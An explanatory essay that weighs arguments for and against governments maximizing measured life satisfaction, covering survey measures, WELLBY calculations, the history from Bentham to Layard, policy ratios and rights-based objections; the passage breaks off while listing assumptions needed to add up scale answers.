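# Should Governments Maximize Measured Happiness? The Arguments For and Against

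## What would it mean for a government to maximize happiness, and where did the idea come from?

Subjective wellbeing, or happiness in everyday language, is people's own reports of how they feel and how they judge their lives. Most rich countries now ask about it in official surveys, and some economists, most prominently Richard Layard of the London School of Economics, hold that governments should choose policies by their effect on people's answers. Philosophers proposed judging policies by their effect on happiness in the eighteenth century, long before these surveys. Economists worked on the idea through the nineteenth century and dropped it in the 1930s, when they came to think that nobody could compare one person's happiness with another's. It returned after psychologists persuaded enough economists that a simple question about happiness gets a meaningful answer.

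### What the surveys measure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life as a whole or some part of it. Affect means pleasant and unpleasant feelings as they occur. Eudaimonia is Aristotle's word for living well, and statisticians use it for the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful.

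The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) provides exact question wording for statistics offices to use. To measure life satisfaction, interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD advises survey designers with room for only one question to choose this one. The phrase "these days" is deliberately loose, to elicit a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. To measure purpose, interviewers ask how worthwhile people feel the things they do in life are, again from 0 to 10. To measure affect, they ask how happy, worried, calm or sad the person felt yesterday, from 0 for not at all to 10 for all of the time. Because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD recommends the affect questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where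 unusual days average out.

The answers can differ, as when a junior doctor in a gruelling year might rate her life at 8 but her happiness yesterday at 3. Most advocates of happiness policy would use the life rating. HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, gives a common reason in its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which is that a life satisfaction rating reflects good and bad feelings as well as a judgement of how one's life compares with one's hopes and with other people's achievements. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, oppose making happiness an official target but give a more modest reason for studying life satisfaction, which is that it is steadier than a passing emotion and does not commit the researcher to any theory of what a good life is. Even so, a government that aimed only at life satisfaction would have no reason to improve the doctor's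 bad days unless they lowered her life rating.

### From ratings to a total

To compare policies, a government needs some way of turning millions of ratings into one number. Economists call the formula that does this a social welfare function. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, ask two things of it. Each person's wellbeing must count the same as anyone else's, and the total must rise when one person gains and nobody loses. The simplest formula that passes is a plain sum:

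S = Σᵢ Wᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and Σ means adding across the whole population. If three people have wellbeing of 5, 7 and 9, social welfare is 21. A policy that raises the first to 6 and lowers the last to 8.5 increases the total to 21.5, so it is an improvement by this formula. Other formulas pass too, including some that give extra weight to the worse off.

Most policies have effects that last for years, so the sum has to run over time as well:

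S* = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ Wᵢₜ

Wᵢₜ is the wellbeing of person i in year t, and δ is a discount rate, which reduces the weight given to wellbeing for each year it lies in the future. Layard and De Neve use the British official figure of 1.5% a year. They discount future wellbeing because the expected benefits may never arrive, but insist that people in the future matter as much as people now. Economists usually discount money at a higher rate. The standard rate in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) is 3.5%, of which two percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and will get less out of an extra pound. That reasoning doesn't apply to a year of happiness, and HM Treasury drops the two points when it discounts effects on health and life. A benefit thirty years away keeps 64% of its value at 1.5% but only 36% at 3.5%.

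Uncertainty justifies only part of the 1.5%, however. HM Treasury attributes 1.0% to catastrophes and other unpredictable risks, and the remaining 0.5% to society's simple preference for having good things sooner. Anyone who thinks wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs has no obvious reason to keep the 0.5%. For projects that run beyond fifty years, HM Treasury tells officials to repeat the calculation without it.

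The unit in these sums is the WELLBY (wellbeing-year), which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A training scheme that raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years therefore produces 400 WELLBYs.

1,000 people × 0.2 points × 2 years = 400 WELLBYs
400 WELLBYs × £13,000 = £5.2 million

The 0.2 points and the two years come from an example in HM Treasury's guidance, which recommends valuing one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Discounting at 1.5% would hardly change the result, because the second year would still count 98.5% as much as the first.

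Births and deaths complicate the sum. If a treatment gives someone an extra year of life at a satisfaction of 6, the formula adds 6 WELLBYs, but that is right only if a rating of 0 marks the point at which a year of life adds nothing. Layard and De Neve accept this assumption as well as the assumption that the scale's steps are equal, which critics dispute. The formula also makes raising the birth rate look like an easy way to increase the total. They avoid that result by counting WELLBYs per person born and leaving out any effect of a policy on the number of births. This restriction is an ethical decision that the formula does not require. John Stuart Mill had also refused to make social welfare depend on the size of the population.

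### Publishing, appraising and maximizing

Discussions of happiness policy often run together three proposals that ask very different things of a government.

The mildest version is to publish happiness figures. By 2023, according to the OECD, close to 90% of its member countries collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative surveys, and more than 80% did so every year. The UK's Office for National Statistics has asked about satisfaction, purpose, happiness and anxiety in its largest household survey since April 2011. These figures can reveal discontent that growth and employment statistics miss, but a government can publish them without ever changing a decision because of them.

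Appraising policies by their effect on happiness goes further. British officials who prepare significant spending proposals must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for weighing costs and benefits. In one of its methods, wellbeing valuation, analysts ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, rather than what a park or a job is worth to them. They then estimate statistically how much difference the park or the job makes to the answers, and convert that difference into money using the WELLBY.

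Yet the manual leaves the choice of objectives to ministers, and an option that fails to meet the objective cannot count as value for money, however many WELLBYs it would yield. If ministers want a railway, officials can use WELLBYs to compare routes, but they cannot use the appraisal to recommend mental health clinics instead. HM Treasury's 2021 guidance does let wellbeing evidence inform ministers earlier, while they are setting priorities, but only as one consideration among several. British politicians mostly talk about happiness data in this supporting role. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 exchange in which an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, about updating the guidance and recommended wellbeing economics as a way of "supplementing conventional economics". Reeves replied that the new manual reaffirmed the importance of considering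 wellbeing, then turned to regional investment.

Maximizing happiness means making its total the purpose of government. *A happy choice*, by Frijters, Clark, Layard and colleagues (2020), proposes this. In Layard and De Neve's notation, a policy passes the test if it increases S*, the discounted sum. Money is limited, so in practice a government would also have to rank policies by how many WELLBYs each pound buys. The railway and the clinics would then compete directly for funding, because both are only ways to raise the total.

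A person can accept one of these proposals and reject another. Frey and Gallus, for example, want the findings of happiness research to enter political debate, but they urge citizens to reject a government that sets out to maximize their happiness.

### Bentham's calculation

Layard and De Neve trace the idea of maximizing happiness back to the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746). Earlier thinkers, from Aristotle to John Locke, had treated happiness as what each person seeks. Hutcheson made it the test of what is right for everyone. He argued that the moral act is the one that produces "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", and that any impartial spectator would agree. The slogan lasted, though it is muddled because it combines two aims that can conflict. The economist Francis Edgeworth later compared it to asking for the greatest illumination with the greatest number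 of lamps. Hutcheson's followers wanted the largest total happiness.

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English philosopher and legal reformer, tried to turn the principle into a procedure. He first meant *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789, as the introduction to a penal code. This helps explain his interest in measurement, since a legislator who sets punishments has to decide how much pain is enough. Bentham starts from the claim that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine both what people will do and what they ought to do. He concludes that legislators should learn to measure them.

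Bentham's method, which later writers named the felicific calculus, uses seven dimensions. For a single pleasure or pain, he considers its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. For an act, he adds fecundity, the chance that the feeling will lead to more of the same kind, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it. The seventh is extent, the number of people affected. He wrote a verse to help readers remember the list, beginning "Intense, long, certain, speedy, fruitful, pure".

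For each person affected, the legislator lists the pleasures and pains that the act produces at once, then those that follow later, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. The legislator then adds up the results for everyone. Suppose a town council must decide whether to let a fair stay open late for one night, with 200 visitors and 50 neighbours who want to sleep. The numbers below are invented.

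| | One visitor | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feeling (intensity × 4 hours) | 3 × 4 = +12 | 5 × 4 = −20 |
| Later pleasures (a 1 in 4 chance of a new friendship worth 8) | +2 | 0 |
| Later pains (a 1 in 2 chance of a headache worth 6; a day of certain tiredness worth 10) | −3 | −10 |
| Balance for one person | +11 | −30 |
| Balance for the group | 200 × 11 = +2,200 | 50 × 30 = −1,500 |

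The total is +700, so the fair should stay open. With 100 neighbours it would be −800, and the fair should close. Propinquity doesn't affect the total because everything happens within a day or so.

The intensity column is the weak spot. Duration can be measured in hours and likelihood as a probability, but Bentham gives no unit for how strongly a person feels, and no rule for comparing one person's 3 with another's 5. He did not expect anyone to go through the exercise before every moral judgement or every law, only to keep it in view as an ideal. He defended it by pointing out that people already reason this way about property, since an estate is worth more the longer the owner can hold it, and the surer and nearer the possession is. But he concedes that buyers and sellers of land never consider the intensity of the pleasure it will bring, because that depends on how each owner uses it.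 The price of land therefore leaves out intensity, which Bentham's sum needs.

### Higher pleasures and an imaginary machine

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who grew up among Bentham's circle, accepted Bentham's principle but questioned whether pleasures could simply be added up. In *Utilitarianism* he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, even when both give the same enjoyment. His test was which kind people prefer once they know both. Layard and De Neve think Mill confused means with ends. In their view, a sense of purpose is valuable because it makes people happier, and virtue is valuable because it makes others happier. This would be a good answer to someone who valued poetry for its effects, but Mill held that some pleasures are better in themselves, and against that view it mostly restates Bentham's position. Life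 satisfaction surveys don't measure the quality of pleasures, so an 8 from a life of pushpin counts the same as an 8 from a life of poetry. If Mill was right, someone would have to decide how much more the poetry counts, and the surveys provide no basis for doing so.

Edgeworth (1845–1926) instead asked for better measurement. Writing in 1881 about *hedonimetry*, the measuring of pleasure, he imagined a perfect instrument that continually recorded the height of a person's pleasure, its index "now flickering with the flutter of the passions", now near zero for hours. The instrument draws a curve, and the happiness in any period is the area under it. An hour at height 3 followed by an hour at height 5 gives a total of 8. Edgeworth also proposed the unit that Bentham lacked, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and counted every such increase as one, whoever felt it.

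Most economists of the time thought that an extra coin brings more happiness to a poor person than to a rich one, so maximizing the sum of happiness would favor redistribution. But if some people have a greater capacity for pleasure than others, the sum counted in that unit is largest when they get the larger share. Edgeworth accepted this, though few reformers would have liked it. It makes the question of who has the greater capacity politically important, and the hedonimeter that might have measured this did not exist.

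### Robbins and the retreat to money

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in 1932 that there is no way to test comparisons between different people's satisfaction. Suppose two people disagree about which of them gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000. An observer can find out what each would choose, and each can compare his own satisfactions by introspection, but neither method can show whether the two are equally satisfied, or whether one gains more than the other loses. Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons all the time and that politics may need them, but he denied that economists could present them as science. He later told the story of a high-caste Brahmin who, after hearing Bentham's doctrine explained, objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins found the claim repugnant, but he could think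 of no experiment that would refute it.

Layard and De Neve connect this turn with behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour and treated inner feelings as inaccessible. Behaviourism's influence surely contributed, although Robbins himself relied on introspection and was not a behaviourist. He also doubted that happiness could be measured even within a single life. In his view, a person can rank situations A, B and C but cannot say whether the step from A to B brings more happiness than the step from B to C. If he was right, there are no quantities of happiness to add up as Bentham proposed.

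Without comparing people's feelings, economists could no longer say whether it is better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. They could approve a change only if somebody gained and nobody lost, which hardly ever happens. Nicholas Kaldor in 1939 and John Hicks in 1940 proposed a test that seemed to avoid such comparisons. Under their test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose a bypass is worth £10 million to drivers and costs shopkeepers £6 million in lost trade. The drivers could pay the shopkeepers £6 million and still be £4 million better off, so the bypass passes the test even if they never pay anything.

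The test measures each person's gain or loss by what he or she would pay or accept. It treats a rich driver's pound as equal in importance to a poor shopkeeper's, so despite looking neutral, it still makes a comparison between persons. HM Treasury now lets officials correct for this. Under the weighting formula in its manual, a pound that goes to a group on half the national median income counts as about £2.46. This weight is a value judgement, as Robbins would have said, and so is the decision to count every pound equally.

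Layard and De Neve argue that the compensation test also gave economists a reason to treat growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a gain in welfare, since if total income rises, the gainers could in principle compensate the losers. Simon Kuznets, who developed the national accounts to study booms and slumps, had warned against treating GDP this way. GDP counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, and it leaves out whatever nobody pays for, such as health, friendship and time with children.

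### Back to Bentham

The idea revived when researchers began asking people to rate their own lives. Hadley Cantril published a large study of people's hopes and life ratings in 1965, and in 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin used survey answers to argue that Americans had grown richer since the war without growing happier. From the early 1980s, the psychologist Ed Diener built the subject into a research field. Because researchers could not observe happiness directly, they checked the answers against things that others can see. According to Frey and Gallus's summary of the findings, people who report more happiness smile more in company, help others more, are less likely to kill themselves and live longer. These findings are good evidence that the answers carry information, but they don't show that one person's 7 is the same as another's, which was Robbins's point and is still disputed.

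The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, took the argument into economics in 1997 in "Back to Bentham?". After Robbins, economists had come to infer people's utility from their choices. "Back to Bentham?" distinguishes this "decision utility" from "experienced utility", which is how good or bad an outcome feels while it lasts, and sets out conditions under which total experienced utility is the area under a curve of momentary ratings. The method resembles Edgeworth's hedonimeter, but with a questionnaire instead of a machine. The distinction matters because experiments suggest that people don't reliably choose what feels best. In one experiment, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another half minute while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial they would rather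 repeat, most picked the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They remembered the milder ending and gave little weight to the length. If choices can go wrong like this, then what people would pay is an unreliable guide to what they will feel, and the money measures of the 1930s lose much of their appeal.

Layard, who had published on human satisfaction and public policy as early as 1980, put the case to a general audience in *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005). He openly revives Bentham's principle and asks governments to adopt it. Like Bentham, he takes happiness to mean feeling good and enjoying life. In their later work, Layard and his colleagues rely mainly on the life satisfaction question. This is a substantial change, because the question asks people to judge their lives rather than report how they feel. Frijters and colleagues defend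 using this question on political grounds, arguing that citizens are agents with their own views, so a government should go by how they evaluate their lives. The doctor with the gruelling year would therefore count as an 8, though Edgeworth's machine would have recorded much less pleasure.

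## Why make happiness the single goal of policy?

Richard Layard, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel have argued for maximizing happiness in several overlapping works. The argument has four premises:

1. A government's goals conflict, so it needs one common measure to choose between them consistently.
2. Happiness is good in itself, while income, health and education are good for the happiness they bring.
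3. Each person's happiness counts equally.
4. Researchers can now measure happiness well enough to guide decisions.

They conclude that a government should spend its money on whatever produces the most happiness.

Governments need a common measure to compare goals, but that doesn't show the measure must be happiness. Layard and De Neve argue that several goals may conflict, and that only an overarching goal makes decisions coherent. A council choosing between repairing roads and running youth clubs does need some way to trade one against the other. But if it always treats one serious injury as equal to fifty club places, it will choose consistently, whatever it thinks about happiness. Advocates can fairly ask where the fifty comes from. The council might base it on what residents want or how they vote, so the case for happiness as the single goal depends mostly on the claim that happiness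 alone is good in itself.

The least disputed premise is that everyone counts equally, but this isn't a reason to choose happiness over other goals. Layard and De Neve point out that Immanuel Kant's ethics, which they reject, also treats every individual as equally important.

Frijters and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence for the claim about measurement. Only about 1% of people in the main British and German household panels leave the life satisfaction question blank, which compares well with the income question. Friends, relatives and interviewers can largely tell how satisfied a person is. Workers dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit later, and unhappily married people are more likely to separate. Frijters and colleagues concede that people can lie, that survey design can easily shift the answers, and that precise estimates need large samples. The evidence is enough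 to compare large groups, but adding up the points, as the WELLBY requires, takes stronger assumptions, which the next section examines.

### Choices as a rival guide

Since Robbins, most economists have inferred what is good for people from what they choose. The cold-water experiment is one reason to doubt this method, and advocates of happiness policy offer two more.

One reason is that people want income partly to keep up with others. Imagine two neighbours who each work five extra hours a week to out-earn the other. Each has shown that he values the extra pay more than the time, but once both have done it, neither is ahead and both have less free time. An economist who added up the value they placed on the pay would still record a gain. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Frijters and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which neighbours of people who had won a luxury car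 in a lottery were much more likely to buy a new car themselves.

The other reason is that people may not know what will satisfy them. If they expect too much from money, they will give up time, sleep and company to earn it and end up less satisfied than they hoped.

### Easterlin's finding and its challengers

Easterlin's 1974 paper is the best-known evidence on how comparison affects happiness. Using surveys from 14 countries around 1960, he found only a weak link between national income and average happiness. Nigeria and West Germany, for example, fell within the same band of average happiness. In the United States, average happiness did not rise between 1956 and 1970, although GDP grew by nearly half. Easterlin argued that this was because people judge their income against other people's and against what they are used to, so the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

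Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied, that the link does not disappear above some level of income, and that satisfaction has tended to rise in countries whose economies grew, though the United States was an exception. Japan had often been cited as an example of growth without happiness, but Stevenson and Wolfers showed that changes in the wording of its survey had hidden a rise. Easterlin and several colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness and income rise and fall together over booms and slumps, but that over ten years or more, faster-growing countries do not gain more happiness than slower ones.

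The advocates agree with Easterlin on long-run trends but accept that later data show a much stronger link between income and life satisfaction across countries than he found. Frijters and colleagues present figures in which income accounts for about half of the explainable differences in life satisfaction between countries, but only about a tenth of those between British adults. They caution that rich countries also tend to have better public services and more social cohesion, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of income.

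The dispute about trends remains open, but the case for happiness policy doesn't depend on Easterlin being right. Researchers on both sides find that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from £20,000 to £40,000 would do about as much for a person as going from £40,000 to £80,000. If so, growth still helps, but each extra pound helps less as people get richer, and a government has good reason to ask whether the money would do more elsewhere.

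Lottery studies give the best estimates of how money affects individuals' life satisfaction, because chance decides who gets the money. Frijters and colleagues rely on a Swedish study of 3,362 winners, whose prizes averaged close to $100,000. A 10% rise in lifetime income raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 points on a 0 to 10 scale, and the effect was still there 20 years later. This effect is small, but it is about twice the usual estimate from ordinary surveys.

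### Do people expect too much from money?

A small effect of income on life satisfaction would make choices a poor guide only if people didn't know it was small. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) tested whether people know. In April 2026 they recruited 3,002 Americans online, and kept 2,775 after excluding people who failed a check for AI use or gave extreme answers. They asked how much an unexpected 20% rise in income would change life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. A random half then read a summary of the research, including the Swedish lottery study, which puts the effect at about 1 point. Afterwards everyone answered again.

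| Expected effect of a 20% rise in income (points out of 100) | On oneself | On the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the summary, everyone | 6.80 | 5.20 |
| Afterwards, those who did not read it | 6.95 | 5.81 |
| Afterwards, those who read it | 4.23 | 2.50 |

The first answers are surprisingly high. The researchers had just told respondents that becoming unemployed lowers satisfaction by about 5.2 points, yet people expected a 20% raise to increase it by more than that. About a third of the change in beliefs lasted a month.

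Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião also asked people to choose between pairs of jobs based on their current or most recent job. Readers of the summary were 0.089 standard deviations less willing to take a job that paid 20% more for 20% longer hours. The estimates for longer commutes, less sleep and respondents' own real decisions were similar in size, but not all were statistically significant. For the real decisions, an AI interviewer asked each person about a dilemma they were facing, such as whether to work extra hours to pay for a wedding, and turned it into a choice between two options. A month later, 71.5% of people had made their decision, and about three quarters of them had chosen the option they earlier said they preferred.

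The size of the error is less certain than the table suggests. The question covered the next 12 months, while the lottery evidence covers effects years after the win. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião assume that a raise feels better at first than it does later, so some respondents may have correctly predicted a bigger short-run gain. The 1-point gain is also an average, and some people will gain more. Still, only a very large early boost could turn 1 point into nearly 7, so most people probably do expect too much.

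This weakens the case for inferring people's welfare directly from their choices. But the experiment also suggests a mild remedy, since a few screens of information made people's expectations more realistic while leaving the decision to them.

### Spending a fixed budget

If a government accepts the four premises, Frijters and colleagues propose that it rank policies by the happiness each produces per pound. It starts with the best and works down until the money runs out. Suppose a regional authority has £100 million and five proposals, with invented figures:

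| Proposal | Cost | WELLBYs | WELLBYs per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling service | £20m | 10,000 | 500 |
| Job training | £30m | 9,000 | 300 |
| Rural buses | £40m | 8,000 | 200 |
| Park repairs | £10m | 1,500 | 150 |
| Bypass | £60m | 6,000 | 100 |

The authority funds everything except the bypass and gets 28,500 WELLBYs. If it built the bypass first, it could then afford only the counselling and two thirds of the training, for a total of 22,000. At the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, the bypass is worth £78 million, which is more than it costs, but the authority still rejects it because the other proposals produce more WELLBYs for the same money.

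The last proposal to get funded sets the standard for new ones. Frijters and colleagues call this cut-off λ and write the rule as:

extra happiness ÷ net cost > λ

Here the cut-off, λ, is 150 WELLBYs per £1 million. A department can compare a new idea with that number without examining every other policy. If it proposes a £10 million scheme that produces 1,800 WELLBYs, or 180 per £1 million, the scheme replaces the park repairs and the cut-off rises to 180.

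The cost in the rule is net of any later savings, which can greatly change the ranking. If the counselling helps people return to work and the government recovers £15 million through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, the net cost falls to £5 million and the rate rises to 2,000 per £1 million. If the government recovers more than £20 million, the service pays for itself and needs no ranking.

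The advocates expect this method to shift money towards mental health. Frijters and colleagues list estimated effects on life satisfaction: doubling a British household's income adds 0.14 points, finding a partner adds 0.28 and recovering from depression adds 0.71. Some of these figures come from natural experiments and others from following the same people over time, which is weaker evidence of cause. Mental illness also accounts for 46% of the variation in British adults' satisfaction that their model explains, but the model explains only 19% of the total variation.

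### The London School of Economics ratios

*Value for Money* (Frayman, Krekel and colleagues, September 2024) applies a version of this method to British policies. It estimates how much each policy improves wellbeing, converts the gain into money and divides it by the net cost to the government. If every WELLBY is given the same monetary value, this ranks policies in the same order as WELLBYs per pound.

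The ratios below come from LSE's 2024 announcement *Public spending must be justified by its wellbeing-to-cost ratio* and from a magazine article by Frayman, Krekel and colleagues. The Lower Thames Crossing is a planned road link between Kent and Essex.

| Policy | Benefit per £1 of net cost |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed apprenticeships | £14 |
| More police officers | over £10 |
| Average road scheme | £3 |
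| Job support for people with severe mental illness | £1.70 |
| Lower Thames Crossing | £1.50 |
| London to Birmingham rail | £1.20 |
| Winter fuel allowance | £1 |

Future Care Capital's *Putting money into mental health services would boost the economy, report finds* (2024) lists the policies that the researchers expect to pay for themselves, including mental health support in schools, NHS Talking Therapies (an English programme discussed later) and looser planning rules for green belt land near commuter stations.

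The background papers show how much of this rests on evidence of cause and effect. *The apprenticeship guarantee* (Frayman, 2024) uses official estimates that a basic, level 2 apprenticeship raises wages by 12% and the chance of having a job by 4 percentage points. A more advanced, level 3 apprenticeship adds a further 13% and 3 points. These estimates come from comparing people who finished an apprenticeship with similar people who dropped out. The comparison adjusts for many differences found in official records, but not for all the reasons people drop out, such as illness or low motivation, which could also harm their later careers. Frayman is cautious elsewhere, counting no benefit for the nearly half of apprentices who don't finish.

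The evidence on therapy in schools starts out stronger. MacLennan (2024), in *Mental health support teams in schools*, uses a review of trials in which 49.4% of children given therapy for anxiety recovered, against 17.8% of untreated children. After allowing for relapses and for children who would have recovered anyway, she estimates that each treated child gains 0.29 healthy years in the first year. She counts a healthy year as 0.7 WELLBYs, so the gain is 0.20 WELLBYs in the first year and about 0.9 over ten years.

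The 0.7 comes mainly from the adult figure of 0.71 in the list above, not from the trials. MacLennan assumes the adult figure also holds for children, though she finds a similar one in data on children after an assumed adjustment. The forecast also covers ten years, while the relapse studies followed children for about 11 months on average. So the trials support the claim that therapy helps children recover from anxiety, but the size and duration of the gain in life satisfaction are partly assumed.

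Across all conditions, MacLennan estimates that treatment costs £676 per child and produces benefits worth 22 times as much, before counting savings. But her figures for behaviour disorders are inconsistent. Multiplying the healthy years by 0.7 gives about 0.9 WELLBYs over ten years, while her table lists about 1.4. Correcting this would lower the ratio to roughly 18, which is still very high.

Errors of this kind need not change the ranking of policies that are far apart. The average road scheme would be better than apprenticeships only if the benefits of apprenticeships were overstated more than fourfold. But the policies between £1 and £1.70 are too close together to rank with any confidence.

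### What advocates want from the Treasury

Layard and his colleagues want ratios like these to decide the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. They cite Keir Starmer's promise as leader of the opposition that the Treasury would weigh the effect of every pound on wellbeing as well as on national income. Frijters and colleagues also want the government to publish a list of its best estimates of what affects life satisfaction, and to let anyone with better evidence challenge them.

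The main demand is still unmet in late 2026, since ministers set the objectives under the Treasury's current manual. The MP who questioned Rachel Reeves in June asked only for an update of the 2021 wellbeing guidance.

Officials seem to make little use of even the methods they already have, though the evidence on this is old and indirect. *Wellbeing in policy*, a working paper from the What Works Centre for Wellbeing that predates the 2021 guidance, called the use of wellbeing evidence in British appraisal "still experimental and immature". In 2024 Layard was still asking for the manual "to be applied", which suggests publishing the guidance had not changed much. The What Works Centre, which Frijters and colleagues had hoped would collect and spread the evidence, closed that year.

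### Is happiness what people want?

Many economists and some philosophers reject the premise that happiness alone is good in itself. They hold instead that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, whether or not it makes her happy. Matthew Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, defends a version that counts only the preferences people would have about their own lives if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Suppose a dying patient wants to know her prognosis, although she correctly expects that knowing it will make her last months less happy. By Adler's standard she is better off if the doctor tells her, but a government that counted only her happiness would have to favor not telling her.

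This view is based on people's informed preferences rather than their actual choices, so their mistaken beliefs about money don't refute it. Adler can agree that people choose badly when they overestimate the benefit of a pay rise. The two sides disagree about people who know which option would make them happier and still want the other one.

Some people knowingly choose what they expect to make them less happy, but they seem to be a minority. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin and several colleagues asked people to choose between options, such as sleeping more and earning less or the reverse, and to say which would give them a happier life. Frijters and colleagues report that there was only one scenario out of 17 in which more than a quarter of people went against their own happiness. Expected happiness explained 38% of the variation in students' choices, and adding eleven other considerations, including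 purpose, status and control over one's life, raised this only to 41%. In 2017 Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between whole lives. Most picked the happier life, but many gave up happiness for better health.

Frijters and colleagues take the small increase from 38% to 41% as a sign that happiness captures most of what matters. But people may assume that whatever they want will make them happy, which would inflate the 38% figure. The 2017 result also casts some doubt on the claim that health matters only because it brings happiness.

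Frijters and colleagues admit to another puzzle: people work much harder for money than its small effect on satisfaction would justify. Advocates mostly say this is because people compare themselves with others and mispredict how satisfied money will make them, while a defender of preferences would say that people also want money for other reasons, such as giving their children a good start. The 2026 experiment gives some support to the second explanation. Reading the research closed nearly half of the gap between the satisfaction people expected from a raise and the 1-point estimate, but barely changed their job preferences. One short lesson is a weak test, but if mistaken hopes of satisfaction were the main reason people want money, correcting those hopes should have changed their preferences more.

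Happiness is a large part of what most people want, probably the largest, but not all of it. That makes it a good measure of benefit in most decisions, but doubtful as the only goal of policy. People's refusal to plug into an imaginary machine that supplies perfect experiences, discussed in a later section, also suggests that they want more than happiness.

### The objection from rights

Adding up happiness can also justify treating a few people terribly. Layard and De Neve discuss a philosophers' example in which a bystander could save five people on a railway track by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. A ban on a minority religion is closer to what governments do. Suppose a majority of one million people dislike a religious minority of 2,000, and banning its worship would raise each majority member's satisfaction by 0.01 points for a year and lower each minority member's by 3. The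 majority would gain 10,000 points in total and the minority would lose 6,000, so the ban would increase total happiness.

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 WELLBYs gained
2,000 × 3 = 6,000 WELLBYs lost

The ban would raise total happiness, because the majority's gains of 10,000 exceed the minority's losses of 6,000. Layard and De Neve would also allow extra weight for the worse off. Counting the minority's losses double would raise them to 12,000, more than the majority's gains, so the ban would be rejected. But a majority twice as large would gain 20,000, and the ban would be justified again.

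Layard and De Neve's main answer is a form of rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules, rather than single acts, by their effect on happiness. If the state could sacrifice people whenever the gains to others outweighed the harm, they argue, millions would live in fear of being next. A society that protects rights by law will therefore be happier, and should protect them for that reason. They deny that rights exist before the law creates them, with one exception, which is everyone's natural right to have their feelings count equally.

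This works well for dangers that anyone might face, such as arbitrary arrest, but less well for the ban, because a secure majority has little reason to fear that it will be next. Layard and De Neve also accept that people should sometimes break a rule, for example by lying to protect a Jew hiding from the Nazis. If total happiness is the test for when to make exceptions, the ban could qualify as one. If the test is something else, happiness is no longer the only goal.

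A better defence is that ministers are bad at predicting happiness and tend to overrate the benefits of what they already want to do, so letting them make exceptions to rights would probably do more harm than good. That supports firm rights, enforced by courts that don't reassess the effects on happiness in each case. But the government would then be maximizing happiness only within limits, and a person who believes in rights for their own sake could accept the same arrangement.

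### Can critics name a better criterion?

Layard and De Neve end by asking readers who find the approach problematic whether they can think of a better criterion. The question is fair, because ministers have to divide the budget somehow, and a critic who only lists objections gives them no alternative to habit and lobbying. But the lack of a better criterion would not show that happiness is the only thing worth pursuing, because the best available measure can still leave out things that matter.

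Governments also have workable alternatives. The Treasury's existing method, which measures benefits in money and can give extra weight to gains for poorer people, already covers most kinds of spending. A government could add happiness data for problems such as noise, loneliness and fear of crime, where prices and choices give little information, and keep rights as fixed limits. Advocates reply that people give biased answers when asked what they would pay for such things, which is a good reason to use happiness data in those cases but not to judge all other policies by happiness.

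Frijters and colleagues model their plan on the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health officials use to compare treatments. A QALY is a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is. It is imperfect, but it has made health spending more consistent. However, its weights come from surveys that ask people to evaluate imagined states of health, so the weights reflect people's preferences about those states rather than how satisfied patients feel. Health officials also adopted the QALY without first agreeing that health, or anything else, is the only goal of government.

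## Can people's answers on a happiness scale be added up?

Suppose a nurse's life satisfaction rises from 4 to 5 and a retired driver's rises from 8 to 9. A government that adds up WELLBYs counts these as equal gains. To do so, it has to assume that:

1. The steps on the scale are equal, so going from 4 to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9.
2. Different people use the scale in the same way, so the nurse at 8 would be exactly as satisfied as the driver at 8.
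3. People keep using it in the same way, so a 5 today means what a 5 meant ten years ago.

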